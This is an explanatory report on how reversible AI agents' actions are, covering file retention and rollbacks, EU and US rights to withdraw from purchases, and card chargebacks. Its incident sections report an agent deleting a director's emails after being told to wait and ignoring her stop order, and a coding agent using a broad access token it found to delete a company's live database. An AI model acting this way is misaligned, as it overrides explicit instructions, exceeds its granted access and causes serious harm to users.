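Version history keeps earlier copies of a file, so a user can recover content that an agent has overwritten. A trash folder doesn't help in this case because the file was never deleted. Microsoft's *Restore a previous version of a file stored in OneDrive* explains that when a user restores an earlier version, the version it replaces stays in the list, so she can undo the restoration. Notion records a version every ten minutes during editing and another two minutes after the last edit. It keeps these versions for 7 days on the free plan, 30 or 90 days on the middle plans and indefinitely on the Enterprise plan. After a week in a free workspace, a page that an agent has rewritten badly is therefore harder to recover than one it has deleted.

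Restoring an old version may also bring back less than the user expects. Restoring a Notion database brings back its pages and their properties, but not the earlier text inside those pages. If an agent has garbled the text of 200 customer records, somebody has to open and restore each page separately.

### What ends the retention period early

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space in Google Drive. Items in the trash still count towards her storage, so moving old videos there frees no space until Drive purges them. To free the space today, the agent has to empty the trash. That ends the undo window for everything in it, including a contract she deleted by mistake the day before.

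Deleting files can also shorten the time that other people's deleted files stay recoverable. SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared workplace files, has two recycle bins. When a user removes an item from the first bin, it moves to a second that only administrators and owners can open, where it stays for the rest of the 93 days. Microsoft's *Restore deleted items from the site collection recycle bin* warns that if this bin exceeds its quota, SharePoint starts purging the oldest items. The quota is twice the site's own storage, but an agent that clears out several large archives could still cause SharePoint to purge files that colleagues deleted weeks earlier. Microsoft keeps backups for another 14 days but can restore only whole sites from them, even to retrieve one spreadsheet.

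Administrators can also change the default periods. Notion's *Custom data retention settings* lets owners of Enterprise workspaces keep pages in the trash for between one day and 10 years. The trash shows how long each page has left, so an agent could check there before deleting anything important.

Some items never pass through the trash. Google's *Gmail messages are missing* says that a user can't recover a discarded draft, and Notion deletes conversations with its AI assistant without moving them to the trash. The trash also doesn't record changes to how mail is organised, such as when OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, wrongly removed email labels in bulk during testing.

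The effect of a deletion also depends on who owns the file. If an agent deletes the contents of a OneDrive folder that a colleague has shared with the user, the files go to the colleague's recycle bin, according to Microsoft's *Restore deleted files or folders in OneDrive*. The user cannot restore them herself and has to tell the colleague what happened. In Google Drive, when the owner of a shared file puts it in the trash, other people can still open it until the purge. This spares them an interruption if the owner restores the file, but the colleagues who use it most may notice nothing for 30 days, then find it missing just after the owner can no longer restore it.

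### When restoring the old state does harm

After a large accident, OneDrive can return a user's whole storage to an earlier point in the last 30 days. If an agent renames 400 files on Monday morning and the user discovers this on Wednesday, she can restore her storage to its state before the renaming. According to Microsoft's *Restore your OneDrive*, this reverses every change since that point, including her own edits. Files created since then move to the recycle bin, where she can retrieve them, and she can also undo the rollback itself. The rollback cannot recover files that someone has already permanently deleted.

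The rollback also doesn't reverse changes to sharing or permissions, according to Microsoft's archived guide to the feature for personal accounts. If an agent shared a folder with a stranger, the stranger still has access afterwards. The guide estimates that the rollback will take under ten minutes for a few thousand changes and a few hours for hundreds of thousands, and it tells users not to change anything while it runs.

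In Notion, restoring a page to its original location also restores access for everyone who had it before. An Enterprise owner can view the original permissions first to see who those people are. This is worth doing, since somebody may have deleted the page because too many people could read it.

Restoring can also erase other people's later work, as in the comparison by Waghmare and Sufi of three ways to undo a file edit. They tried each method on four versions of the file in four situations, for 48 observations in all. The table shows the 36 in which a saved copy of the original file was available:

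| After the agent's edit | Copy back the original | Restore only if the file is unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody edits the file | restores it, 4 of 4 | restores it, 4 of 4 | restores it, 4 of 4 |
| a colleague edits another paragraph | erases the colleague's edit, 4 of 4 | leaves the file alone, 4 of 4 | removes only the agent's edit, 4 of 4 |
| a colleague edits the same line | erases the colleague's edit, 4 of 4 | leaves the file alone, 4 of 4 | leaves the file alone, 4 of 4 |

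In the other 12 observations the system could not save a copy first, so it withheld the agent's edit.

If a colleague edits a file after an agent has changed it, a three-way merge can remove the agent's changes and keep the colleague's. The software compares the original file, the agent's version and the current version. Differences between the first two are the agent's changes, and differences between the last two are the colleague's. If both changed the same line, a person has to choose.

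Copying back the original is the simplest method to build. However, eight trials erased a colleague's edit, and a developer who checks only whether the original text has returned would count all eight as successes.

The same problem appeared in Git, a program that stores a project's history as a series of recorded changes called "commits". A common undo command moves the project back one commit while leaving the files on disk as they are. This worked when the agent's commit was still the latest. If a colleague had since added another, the command removed the colleague's commit from the current history and left the agent's in place, because it counts back from the latest commit no matter who made it. The undo also failed when the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work. It restored the files but not Git's record that a merge had been in progress.

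Waghmare and Sufi also tested a tool that lets an agent change rows in an SQLite database. The tool commits each change before it reports back, so the database's rollback command had nothing to undo, as Gray's account of transactions would predict. The test program could restore the old value by saving it in advance and writing it back only if the row still held the value the agent had put there. This preserved later edits, whether to the same row or a different one.

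Unsaved text in a browser produced the least predictable results. The tests closed a tab containing a half-written draft and then tried to get the draft back:

- Reopening the closed tab restored the text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.
- Text in an editor that supports formatting disappeared in all three browsers.
- If the page saved a copy after every change, the full draft returned in all three.
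- If the page had saved only the first edit, opening it afresh brought back that early version.

The last result could mislead an agent, because a check that the box contains text would pass even with the end of the draft missing. A developer also can't give "close tab" a single reversibility rating, since the outcome depends on how each website stores what people type.

These small tests on artificial files did not cover simultaneous editing. The colleague always edited after the agent did, whereas real people may type while an undo is running. The researchers also controlled Safari through its ordinary windows but ran the other browsers automatically without a display, so the difference in results may not come from Safari itself.

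### An agent in Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to her main mailbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox. This time the agent began deleting mail. Fortune (2026) quotes her description of watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox". She ordered it to stop from her phone, but this had no effect, so she ran to the computer where it was working.

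Yue said her real inbox was too large. When a session grows longer than the model can take in at once, the agent's software compresses the earlier part, and she believed this had dropped her instruction to wait. She wasn't certain that this was the whole cause. In a reply reproduced in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had removed the "be proactive" instructions she could find but might have missed something.

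The reports differ on how much mail the agent deleted. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) reports over 200 emails, and an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete them. These accounts don't establish whether the messages went to a trash folder or whether Yue got them back.

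How much she lost depends on that missing detail. With Gmail's defaults, she could have restored 200 messages from the trash in a few minutes, with some extra sorting if she had deliberately deleted others the same day. If the agent had deleted them permanently, she would have needed an administrator, and a personal account has none. The episode is therefore good evidence that an agent can ignore an instruction to wait, but only weak evidence of how much harm a mailbox deletion does. Conditions for recovery were also favourable, because she was watching and knew at once that something had gone wrong.

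### A company database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026 (the date given by the AI Incident Database), a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car rental companies. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports PocketOS founder Jeremy Crane's account that the agent ran into a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database, and deleting it took about nine seconds.

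In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains Railway's side of the incident. When a person deleted a volume on Railway's website, the company already waited 48 hours before erasing anything, so the deletion could be undone. But the agent sent its request through Railway's programming interface, where deletion was immediate. The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer. The token covered everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project.

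The backups seemed to be gone too. Railway's interface showed them as unavailable, because deleting the volume had also triggered the deletion of its backups. Railway's documentation warns about this: "Backups protect against data mistakes, not against deleting the volume itself." Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway's first messages to PocketOS indicated that it couldn't recover the data.

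Railway recovered the database from separate copies that it keeps at another site in case of fires, hardware failures and similar disasters. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. But Crane's public post of 25 April already described a 30-hour crisis, and he did not announce the recovery until the following day. Most of the time PocketOS spent without its data therefore passed before Crane reached somebody who knew about the other copies and could use them.

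Crane at first reported losing three months of reservations, along with new customer registrations. Railway says that PocketOS now has all its data back, and Crane has confirmed the recovery, so no records are known to be permanently lost. The deletion still caused more than a day of disruption for PocketOS and the rental companies that depended on it. Any bookings they took on paper in that time would also have needed entering afterwards, because a restored database contains only what it held before the deletion.

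Other customers may not get the same help. In the Railway forum thread *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, shkumbin asked for the return of a project that had been gone for a few months. Railway replied automatically that it doesn't restore data after "user-initiated actions like this". The two outcomes may be consistent, since a deletion from months ago is a harder case than one from the day before. Still, Crane's post about his lost database drew more than 6.8 million views, and it isn't clear that a customer who drew less attention would have reached the chief executive. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a worse outcome, in which months of editing work were reportedly lost.

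Railway has since extended its website's 48-hour deletion delay to its API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. This would have protected PocketOS, whose customers needed their reservations every day and would have noticed the loss in time. It would not protect a less busy system that an agent deletes at 6 p.m. on a Friday, because the delay would end on Sunday evening, before staff returned on Monday.

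### Checking whether something "can be restored"

Claims that an action is restorable deserve some suspicion. Of the 31 agent tools that Waghmare and Sufi's draft list put in the class for exact restoration, only one stayed there after Sufi's review, and the other 30 moved to more severe classes. The review differed from the draft partly over who is able to carry out a recovery, which is easy to overlook. Before an agent deletes or overwrites something on the strength of a possible restoration, it or its developer can ask:

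1. How long will the copy last? The answer should come from the settings of the account in question, since administrators change the defaults. The agent should also check whether a later step in its own task will empty the trash.
2. Who has the authority to restore it? If that is an administrator, a colleague or a hosting company, the time needed to reach them counts as part of the recovery, and they may refuse.
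3. What exactly will come back? Contents may return without sharing settings, labels or the text inside database pages. Deleting and restoring an unimportant item of the same kind will reveal most of these gaps.
4. What happens to changes that other people make in the meantime? A safe restoration removes only the agent's change, and stops if somebody has since altered the same thing.
5. Will anyone notice the loss while the copy still exists?

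The last question is often the hardest, because it depends on people's habits more than on the service. Suppose that people look for a certain file at random times, on average once every 90 days. The chance that somebody looks for it within d days of its deletion is

1 − e^(−d/90).

This comes to 28% for the 30 days that Google Drive keeps deleted files, and 64% for the 93 days that a OneDrive work account keeps them. Use is often seasonal, which can make the odds much worse. A user may need her receipts only when she prepares her tax return each January. If an agent deletes them in May, both retention periods will end before she opens the folder.

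## Cancelling orders, returning goods and getting refunds

A user can take a file out of the trash on her own, but she needs the shop to pay her a refund. Undoing a purchase therefore usually means compensation, and how well it works depends on whether the shop is legally required to cooperate. European Union law requires shops to take back most things that consumers buy online. In the United States, shops largely decide for themselves whether to accept returns.

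The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) gives consumers the right to cancel a distance purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. This right of withdrawal helps when an AI agent makes a mistake, because the user doesn't have to show whether she, the agent or the shop caused it. But the right applies only when a consumer, meaning somebody buying for purposes outside her work, buys from a trader. If an agent orders printer paper for a company, or a used bicycle from a private seller, the user has no right of withdrawal, even on a website where her personal purchases from traders are covered.

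### From the order to the worn shoe

Cancelling is cheapest before the shop dispatches the goods. An EU consumer can withdraw before anything has arrived, even without a "cancel order" button, because the directive fixes only the day on which her withdrawal period ends. Withdrawal ends both sides' obligations, and the shop must refund what she paid. She pays no return postage because there is nothing to send back. However, she may have only hours before the parcel leaves the warehouse.

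After dispatch the buyer has the same right, but she will normally have to receive the parcel and send it back. If the parcel gets lost on the way to her, the shop bears the loss, because the risk passes to her only when she, or somebody she has named, takes possession. An agent can accidentally give up this protection by arranging a courier that the shop didn't offer. The risk then passes as soon as the shop hands the parcel to the courier, and the buyer has to pursue the courier if the parcel disappears.

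Late delivery can give the buyer a separate right to end the contract. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, the shop has 30 days to deliver. If it misses the deadline, the buyer must normally allow it a reasonable extra period before she can end the contract. She can end it at once if she told the shop before ordering that delivery by a certain date was essential. An agent buying shoes for a Saturday race could therefore secure this option for its user by telling the shop, before ordering, that the shoes must arrive in time for the race.

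The 14 days run from the day the goods arrive. If an order comes in several parcels, they run from the day the last one arrives, so a delayed pair of socks also extends the period for shoes that came earlier. If the agent has sent a present to the user's nephew, they run from the day he receives it. If he waits more than two weeks to mention that he already has the game, the user can no longer withdraw from the purchase.

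To withdraw after delivery, the buyer goes through these steps:

1. She sends the shop a clear statement that she is withdrawing, before the window closes. It counts from when she sends it, but she has to be able to prove that she did, so an agent should keep a copy. Posting the goods back without a message is risky, because the directive requires a statement.
2. She sends the goods back within 14 days of the statement. She pays the return postage, unless the shop has agreed to pay it or failed to tell her that she would have to.
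3. The shop refunds the price and the original delivery charge within 14 days of the statement. It may wait until it has the goods or proof that she has posted them, whichever comes first, so a photo of the postal receipt can bring the refund forward.

The shop only has to refund delivery up to the price of its cheapest standard option. If an agent chooses express delivery by default, a user who withdraws from the purchase will not get the extra cost back.

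Using the goods doesn't end the right to withdraw, but it can reduce the refund. The buyer may handle them as much as she needs to establish what they are like and whether they work, but she is liable for any value they lose through further handling. Trying shoes on at home shouldn't reduce the refund, but a ten-kilometre run in them probably will. The directive has no scale for the deduction, so she and the shop may disagree about the amount. For a service, she pays for the part she has already received, but only if she expressly asked for an early start. For example, if she asked for a €30 monthly service to start immediately and withdraws after 6 of 30 days, she owes €6.

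Apart from these costs, the buyer incurs no liability for withdrawing, so an EU shop cannot deduct a restocking fee from the refund after a valid withdrawal. Contract terms that restrict the right to withdraw don't bind her. If she also bought accidental damage cover for the goods through the shop, that contract normally ends when she withdraws from the purchase, so an agent doesn't have to find and cancel each linked contract, as it would have to in a saga.

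If a shop doesn't tell buyers about their right of withdrawal, the withdrawal period ends 12 months later than it otherwise would, or 14 days after the shop does inform them. Buyers are also not liable for lost value. This may affect many purchases. The law firm Freshfields reports that, in the European Commission's "Fitness Check" of consumer law for the digital market, only 54% of traders provided the required information, often in an unsatisfactory form. The extra months could be hard to use, though, because a shop that ignores this duty may also resist paying a refund a year later.

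### Purchases that the right doesn't cover

The directive lists several exceptions. For an agent, the important difference is between purchases that are final as soon as they are ordered and purchases that become final because of something the buyer does later.

| Purchase | When the buyer has no right of withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Goods made to her specifications or clearly personalised | from the order onwards |
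| Goods that spoil or expire quickly | from the order onwards |
| Hotel rooms, car hire, catering and leisure services for a specific date or period | from the order onwards |
| Goods or services whose price follows a financial market | from the order onwards |
| Goods sealed for health or hygiene reasons | once she breaks the seal |
| Sealed recordings and software | once she breaks the seal |
| Downloads, streaming and other digital content | once supply begins, if she agreed to that and accepted losing the right, and the trader confirmed it |
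| Paid services | once the trader has fully performed them, if she agreed to the early start and accepted losing the right |

Package holidays and passenger transport, such as flights and trains, are not on this list because the directive's rules on withdrawal don't apply to them. A user may therefore have a stronger right to return a €15 phone case than to cancel a €900 package holiday.

The exception for hotel rooms and concert seats reflects how the trader loses money. A shop can put returned shoes back on the shelf, but a hotel that has held a room for a guest on Friday night can't sell that night once it has passed. Hotels often offer free cancellation anyway, at a higher rate or until a certain date. The contract sets those terms, so an agent has to read them for each booking.

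A small choice during the order can also remove the right to cancel. Suppose a shop offers free engraving on a water bottle, and the agent fills in the user's initials because the form has a field for them. The price stays the same, but the bottle is now a personalised item that the shop can refuse to take back. This exception applies even if the shop hasn't started work, so the user can cancel an hour later only if the shop agrees. If the bottle leaks, the user can still rely on the separate legal guarantee for faulty goods.

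Mistaken orders are easier to undo when the goods are sealed. If an agent orders the wrong earphones and they arrive in a hygiene seal, the order is not yet final, because the user can look at the box and decide whether to open it.

An agent buying digital content can give up the user's right of withdrawal without asking her. Shops often ask the buyer to tick a box to let the download begin immediately and to acknowledge that she loses this right by doing so. An agent trying to complete the task has good reason to tick it. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act series topic 4 digital subscriptions* describes such waivers as common in streaming and gaming. If the user doesn't need the film or game that day, a developer could have the agent look for a way to start later or ask her before ticking the box.

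A consumer who wins a camera from a trader in an online-only auction can normally withdraw, as with any other distance purchase. The directive excludes public auctions from the right of withdrawal, but it defines these as auctions that buyers can attend in person.

### The withdrawal button

Consumers have sometimes found the right of withdrawal hard to use even when they clearly had it. Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update* describes buyers who had to search for a form, write their own email or find their way through a shop's customer support. Each obstacle takes time, and a buyer who gives up gets no refund.

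An amending law, Directive (EU) 2023/2673, is meant to remove these obstacles. It applies from 19 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Consumer Rights Directive* page, and requires online traders to provide a withdrawal function, usually a button. ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function* explains that consumers must be able to withdraw where they made the contract, such as on the shop's website or app. They can still withdraw by form or email.

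Heywood's *EU withdrawal buttons required for consumer online contracts from June 19 2026* describes a two-stage function in which the buyer first chooses to withdraw and then confirms. The duty to provide it applies to any trader that targets EU consumers, wherever the trader is based. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the duty does not cover contracts made in person, by telephone or by email, or contracts for personalised goods, perishable goods and certain hotel bookings. An agent that orders by email may therefore have to withdraw by email too.

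The second click is useful because a withdrawal can be a mistake. An agent asked to return one of two jackets might pick the wrong order number. The directive gives the buyer no right to revive a contract she has ended, so she would have to order again at the current price, and only if the shop still has the jacket in her size. Cancelling an order during a sale can therefore be harder to reverse than placing it, although agents may treat "cancel" as the cautious option.

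Early evidence suggests that many shops have not complied. *Widerrufsbutton?* (Halm, 2026), in the German trade magazine iBusiness, reports a check in which almost one in three German shops had no withdrawal button. Germany had already passed its national law, so missing legislation doesn't explain the gap. Shortly before the deadline, Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* reported that Belgium had not passed its law and described the uncertainty for Belgian companies. One check in one country can't establish a European rate, but it does show that an agent shouldn't assume every shop has the button. A shop without one must still accept a clear withdrawal by email.

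### Online purchases in the United States

American consumers have no general federal right to cancel an online purchase just because they have changed their minds. People sometimes assume they have three days to cancel, probably because of the Cooling-Off Rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. According to the FTC, that rule covers certain sales at the buyer's home, workplace or dormitory, or at a seller's temporary location, such as a hotel room or fairground. It excludes sales made entirely online, as well as sales below $25 at home and below $130 at temporary locations.

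An American buyer's options after ordering therefore depend mainly on the shop. It may offer free returns for 90 days, charge a restocking fee, give store credit instead of money or sell everything as final. These terms can differ between two sellers on the same marketplace. FindLaw adds that buyers can cancel online and mail orders if shipping is delayed, and that some states give further rights for contracts such as gym memberships and diet programmes. If an agent learns from experience with one shop that shoes are returnable, the same may not be true at other shops.

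American law gives air travellers a right that the EU directive doesn't. The US Department of Transportation's 24-hour rule requires airlines to choose between holding a reservation at the quoted fare for 24 hours without payment and letting the customer cancel within 24 hours without a penalty. The rule applies only to bookings made at least seven days before departure. It binds airlines but not separate travel agencies, so booking through a comparison site to save $10 may mean giving up the free cancellation.

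With the hold, no money leaves the user's account, but neither the hold nor free cancellation helps if the news she is waiting for takes more than 24 hours to arrive. Free cancellation also doesn't restore the options she had before booking. Suppose an agent books a flight for the 12th instead of the 13th and the user cancels it the next morning. She gets the full fare back, but overnight somebody else may have taken the last cheap seat for the 13th.

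### Returning a €120 pair of shoes

The cost of the same mistake can vary greatly with the terms of the purchase. Suppose an agent orders running shoes one size too small for a user in an EU country. The shoes are on sale for €120, down from €150, and standard delivery costs €5. They arrive three days later. Return postage costs €6, and the sale ends before the user tries them on. These prices and the shop's terms below are invented.

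In the first case, on day 5 she tries the shoes on indoors, withdraws from the purchase and posts them back with proof of posting. The shop must refund all €125 by day 19. She loses €6 and perhaps half an hour.

In the second case, she is travelling and opens the box on day 24, a week after her right of withdrawal ended on day 17. Under its own policy, the shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery, but it deducts a 15% restocking fee, doesn't refund the delivery charge and sends the money two weeks after it receives the parcel. The fee is €18, so she gets €102 back. The fee, delivery charge and return postage cost her €29 in total. If the parcel takes three days to reach the shop, the money arrives on day 41.

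In the third case, the agent has had her name stitched on the heels. The shop refuses the return, as the directive allows. She spends an hour selling the shoes second-hand for €30, which leaves her €95 out of pocket.

She still needs shoes that fit, and these now cost €30 more than they did in the sale:

| | Legal withdrawal | Shop policy with a fee | Personalised shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund from the shop | €125 | €102 | nothing |
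| Return postage | €6 | €6 | none |
| Recovered by resale | nothing | nothing | €30 |
| Net loss on the wrong pair | €6 | €29 | €95 |
| Lost sale price on the right pair | €30 | €30 | €30 |
| Total loss | €36 | €59 | €125 |
| Refund arrives | by day 19 | day 41 | never |
| Her own time | half an hour | half an hour | one hour |

Even in the first case, where the law works as intended, most of the loss comes from no longer being able to buy at the old price. A refund returns what she paid, but the directive doesn't oblige the shop to sell her another pair on the old terms. If the right size had sold out, she would have lost the chance to buy the shoes at all, and the table has no figure for that loss.

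If she had gone for a run in the shoes before withdrawing, and the shop could show that they had lost €50 in value, her loss on the wrong pair would rise from €6 to €56. An agent that checked the order confirmation against her usual size a minute after ordering could have cancelled before dispatch and bought the right pair during the sale, with no lasting loss. It would do best to order the right pair before cancelling the wrong one, in case her size sold out in between.

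She also needs enough money to cover both purchases until the refund arrives. In the first case, if she buys the replacement at once, she will have paid €125 and then €155 before she gets the €125 back. Many people can wait two weeks for €125, but someone whose rent is due in the meantime may face an overdraft charge, which the shop doesn't have to reimburse.

A buyer who orders the wrong pair loses 5% to 79% of its price, depending on the date, the shop's terms and whether the pair has a line of stitching. Before paying, an agent could look up all of these factors except how soon the user will open the box.

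### Subscriptions and free trials

A subscription keeps adding charges until someone cancels it. The right of withdrawal lets a customer cancel the contract from near its start and get a refund, minus a charge for any service already used. The right of ordinary cancellation lets them stop only future charges, usually at the end of a billing period.

Inside Privacy points out that EU consumers can withdraw from a subscription only once, at the start of the contract, even if it begins with a free trial. For services and digital content, the 14-day withdrawal period starts on the day the contract is made. If an agent signs a user up for a 30-day free trial that turns into a €120 annual plan, and the provider explained the terms properly, the user's right of withdrawal ends on day 14, before the first charge on day 30. For regular deliveries of goods, such as a monthly bag of coffee, the 14 days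 start with the first delivery.

Surprise charges after trials are common. According to Freshfields, 29% of consumers in the Fitness Check reported that free trials often turned into paid subscriptions without their knowledge, and 90% had been asked for payment details at the start of a trial. An agent could make this worse, because the user may not know that it has signed up for a trial. It could also help by recording the date of the first charge and cancelling in time, if someone has told it to.

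Freshfields' *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act part 7* explains that EU law requires no equivalent of the withdrawal button for cancelling after the 14 days. Under the Commission's guidance, leaving a subscription should be as easy as joining it, but traders have little concrete instruction on how to achieve that. Germany and France do require a cancel button. ECC-Net, a network of consumer advice centres that campaigns for stronger protection, wants cancellation everywhere in the EU to take no more than two or three clicks.

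In the United States, a 2010 federal law requires online sellers to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. The FTC tried to add a more detailed "click-to-cancel" rule, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had made procedural errors in adopting it. An American user's cancellation rights therefore depend partly on the state where she lives.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), an EU regulation on unfair commercial practices. Article 20 would require traders to send a reminder before a free trial becomes a paid contract, and the customer would have to actively accept the change (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid subscription*). If the customer did nothing, the trial would end and no payments would start. Other articles cover reminders before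 automatic renewals and ways to end a contract.

None of this is law yet. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that Parliament and Council have yet to take positions and that the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, so they cannot protect anyone before late 2027. Until then, the risk of signing up depends on the kind of trial. Nordqvist contrasts a service that takes a card on the first day and charges it automatically with one that stops the paid features until the customer has seen the price and agreed. An agent can sign its user up for the second kind at little risk, because she pays nothing if she forgets about it.

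### When the agent made the mistake

An American user whose agent orders the wrong thing may find that nobody else accepts responsibility. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (2026) compares using an agent to lending someone a credit card, because the bank regards the purchase as authorised whatever the user wanted. The article relies mainly on Aaron Painter, who calls this "the new refund trap". Painter runs Nametag, which sells identity checks, and he proposes that agents verify identity more often. That could stop a thief from using the agent, but it wouldn't stop an authorised agent from choosing the wrong size.

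If the shop refuses a refund, the user may still be able to dispute the payment through her bank. Different rules apply there, and the dispute is less likely to succeed if the shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

Where the EU right of withdrawal applies, nobody has to decide who was at fault for a purchase. For other purchases, the law is unsettled. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), which presents a paper by the law professor Christoph Busch for the European think tank CERRE, points out that consumer law assumes a human buyer. A consumer must explicitly acknowledge that an order obliges her to pay, and it is unresolved whether an AI agent can do this for her. Existing rules also leave largely open how the consumer, the agent's provider and the trader should share the loss from a wrong purchase.

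The same doubt presumably applies to the box that waives the right of withdrawal for a download. If an agent's tick doesn't count as the user's consent, the user may still be able to withdraw. But she would have to argue this with the trader, possibly in court, and hardly anyone would do that over a €12 film. The waiver is therefore final in practice, whatever the legal answer turns out to be.

The rule on default options is clearer. If a shop adds insurance to the basket through a pre-ticked box and the agent fails to untick it, the directive entitles the buyer to get that payment back, because the shop needed her express consent and inferred it from a default. The rule doesn't help if the box started empty and the agent ticked it, so a record of which boxes the agent changed could determine who pays for the insurance.

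Busch argues that rules should distinguish an agent whose user confirms every step from one that completes transactions alone, and that developers should build consent and redress into the technical protocols through which agents buy. Building them into the protocols would help with returns in particular, because much of consumer law assumes a person looking at a screen, while an agent may order directly through a shop's programming interface, which has no page on which to display a withdrawal button. If the shop's reply to an order included the last day for withdrawal, the return cost and a command for cancelling, the agent would have roughly what Gray wanted every completed step to provide. According to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026), the Commission's proposal would give consumers "clear rights" when an AI agent buys for them.

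## Reversing a payment through a bank or card network

Unlike a refund, which the shop issues, a chargeback doesn't need the shop's consent. The buyer's bank takes the card payment back through the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, and the shop has to contest the chargeback to keep the money. The buyer needs a reason that her bank accepts, and "my agent bought the wrong thing" may not be one.

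In *How can I get a refund on a product or service*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advises buyers to ask the seller first. According to an article in Retail Today, a refund usually reaches the buyer sooner than a reversal through the bank and spares the shop extra fees. Many people go to their bank anyway. Visa handled 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019.

### How a chargeback works

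Besides the network, two banks take part: the issuer, which gave the buyer her card, and the acquirer, which handles card payments for the shop. A dispute typically goes through these steps:

1. Claim: the buyer tells the issuer what went wrong, and the issuer assigns the claim to a category, such as fraud or goods not as described.
2. Provisional credit: the issuer often puts the money back in her account while it investigates. It also charges the amount back to the acquirer, which takes it from the shop.
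3. Response: the shop accepts the loss or sends evidence, such as an order confirmation and proof of delivery. According to Lorikeet's *How to Automate Payment Disputes*, it has 7 to 21 days, depending on the network.
4. Decision: the issuer weighs the evidence. If the two banks still disagree, the network can decide which of them pays.
5. Outcome: the credit becomes permanent, or the issuer takes it back.

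The law determines what the issuer owes the buyer, while the network's rules determine whether the issuer can pass the loss on. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that in fraud cases the issuer generally pays first and may then shift the loss to the acquirer.

### Legal grounds and time limits

Regulation Z covers US credit cards. As Marqeta's *Disputes Regulation Z* explains, the buyer has 60 days to report a "billing error" after the issuer sends the first statement that shows it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the issuer must acknowledge her notice within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two complete billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Until then, she can withhold the disputed amount. Akerman's *Practice Update* notes that the issuer may not give her a bad credit report for withholding it, or close her account because she disputed a charge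 in good faith.

The billing errors listed in the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.13*, the official commentary on these rules, include late delivery, delivery to the wrong place, the wrong quantity and goods different from those agreed. Complaints about the quality of goods that the buyer has accepted are excluded. Another part of Regulation Z lets her raise that kind of claim against the shop with the card issuer, but she must first have tried to settle with the shop, and she can withhold only what she still owes for the purchase. This right normally applies only to purchases above $50 made in her home state or within 100 miles of her address.

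Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. With these payments, the money has already left the account, so provisional credit matters more. According to *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook, a bank has 10 business days to investigate, or 20 for a new account, and generally must credit the customer provisionally if it needs more time. It then has up to 45 days in total, or 90 for point-of-sale payments and transfers that start abroad. Bank examiners have found that some banks gave the credit late or left out interest.

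The bank must give the customer full use of the credit during the investigation, although it may hold back up to $50 in some cases, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers*. If the bank finds no error, it can take the money back, but it must then honour certain payments from the account for five business days, according to FinTech Futures' *CFPB Field Hearing*. A customer who has already spent the credit has that long to replace it.

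Regulation E covers errors in the transfer itself, such as a wrong amount or a payment by a thief. It gives no grounds to dispute a payment over a missing parcel or a broken kettle. Debit card holders rely for those disputes on the card network's rules, which can change without any change in the law.

In the United Kingdom, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes a credit card company jointly liable with the shop for misrepresentation or breach of contract. The item must cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The buyer can claim the full loss even if she paid only the deposit by card. The section sets no deadline of its own, so she normally has six years in England and Wales, the usual limit for contract claims. UK chargebacks follow card network rules and have much shorter deadlines, but they can cover debit card payments and cheaper goods.

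| Complaint | Regulation Z, US credit card | Regulation E, US debit card | Section 75, UK credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief used the card | covered | covered | separate rules on unauthorised payments |
| The goods never arrived | covered | network rules only | covered |
| The shop sent something else | covered | network rules only | covered |
| The goods are faulty and the buyer accepted them | only under the narrower right | network rules only | covered |
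| The shop sent exactly what the agent ordered | probably not covered | probably not covered | not covered |

Section 75 doesn't cover an agent's mistake, because the shop has kept its side of the contract. But if the agent chose a desk because the shop's page gave the wrong width, the desk doesn't match its description and the buyer has a claim.

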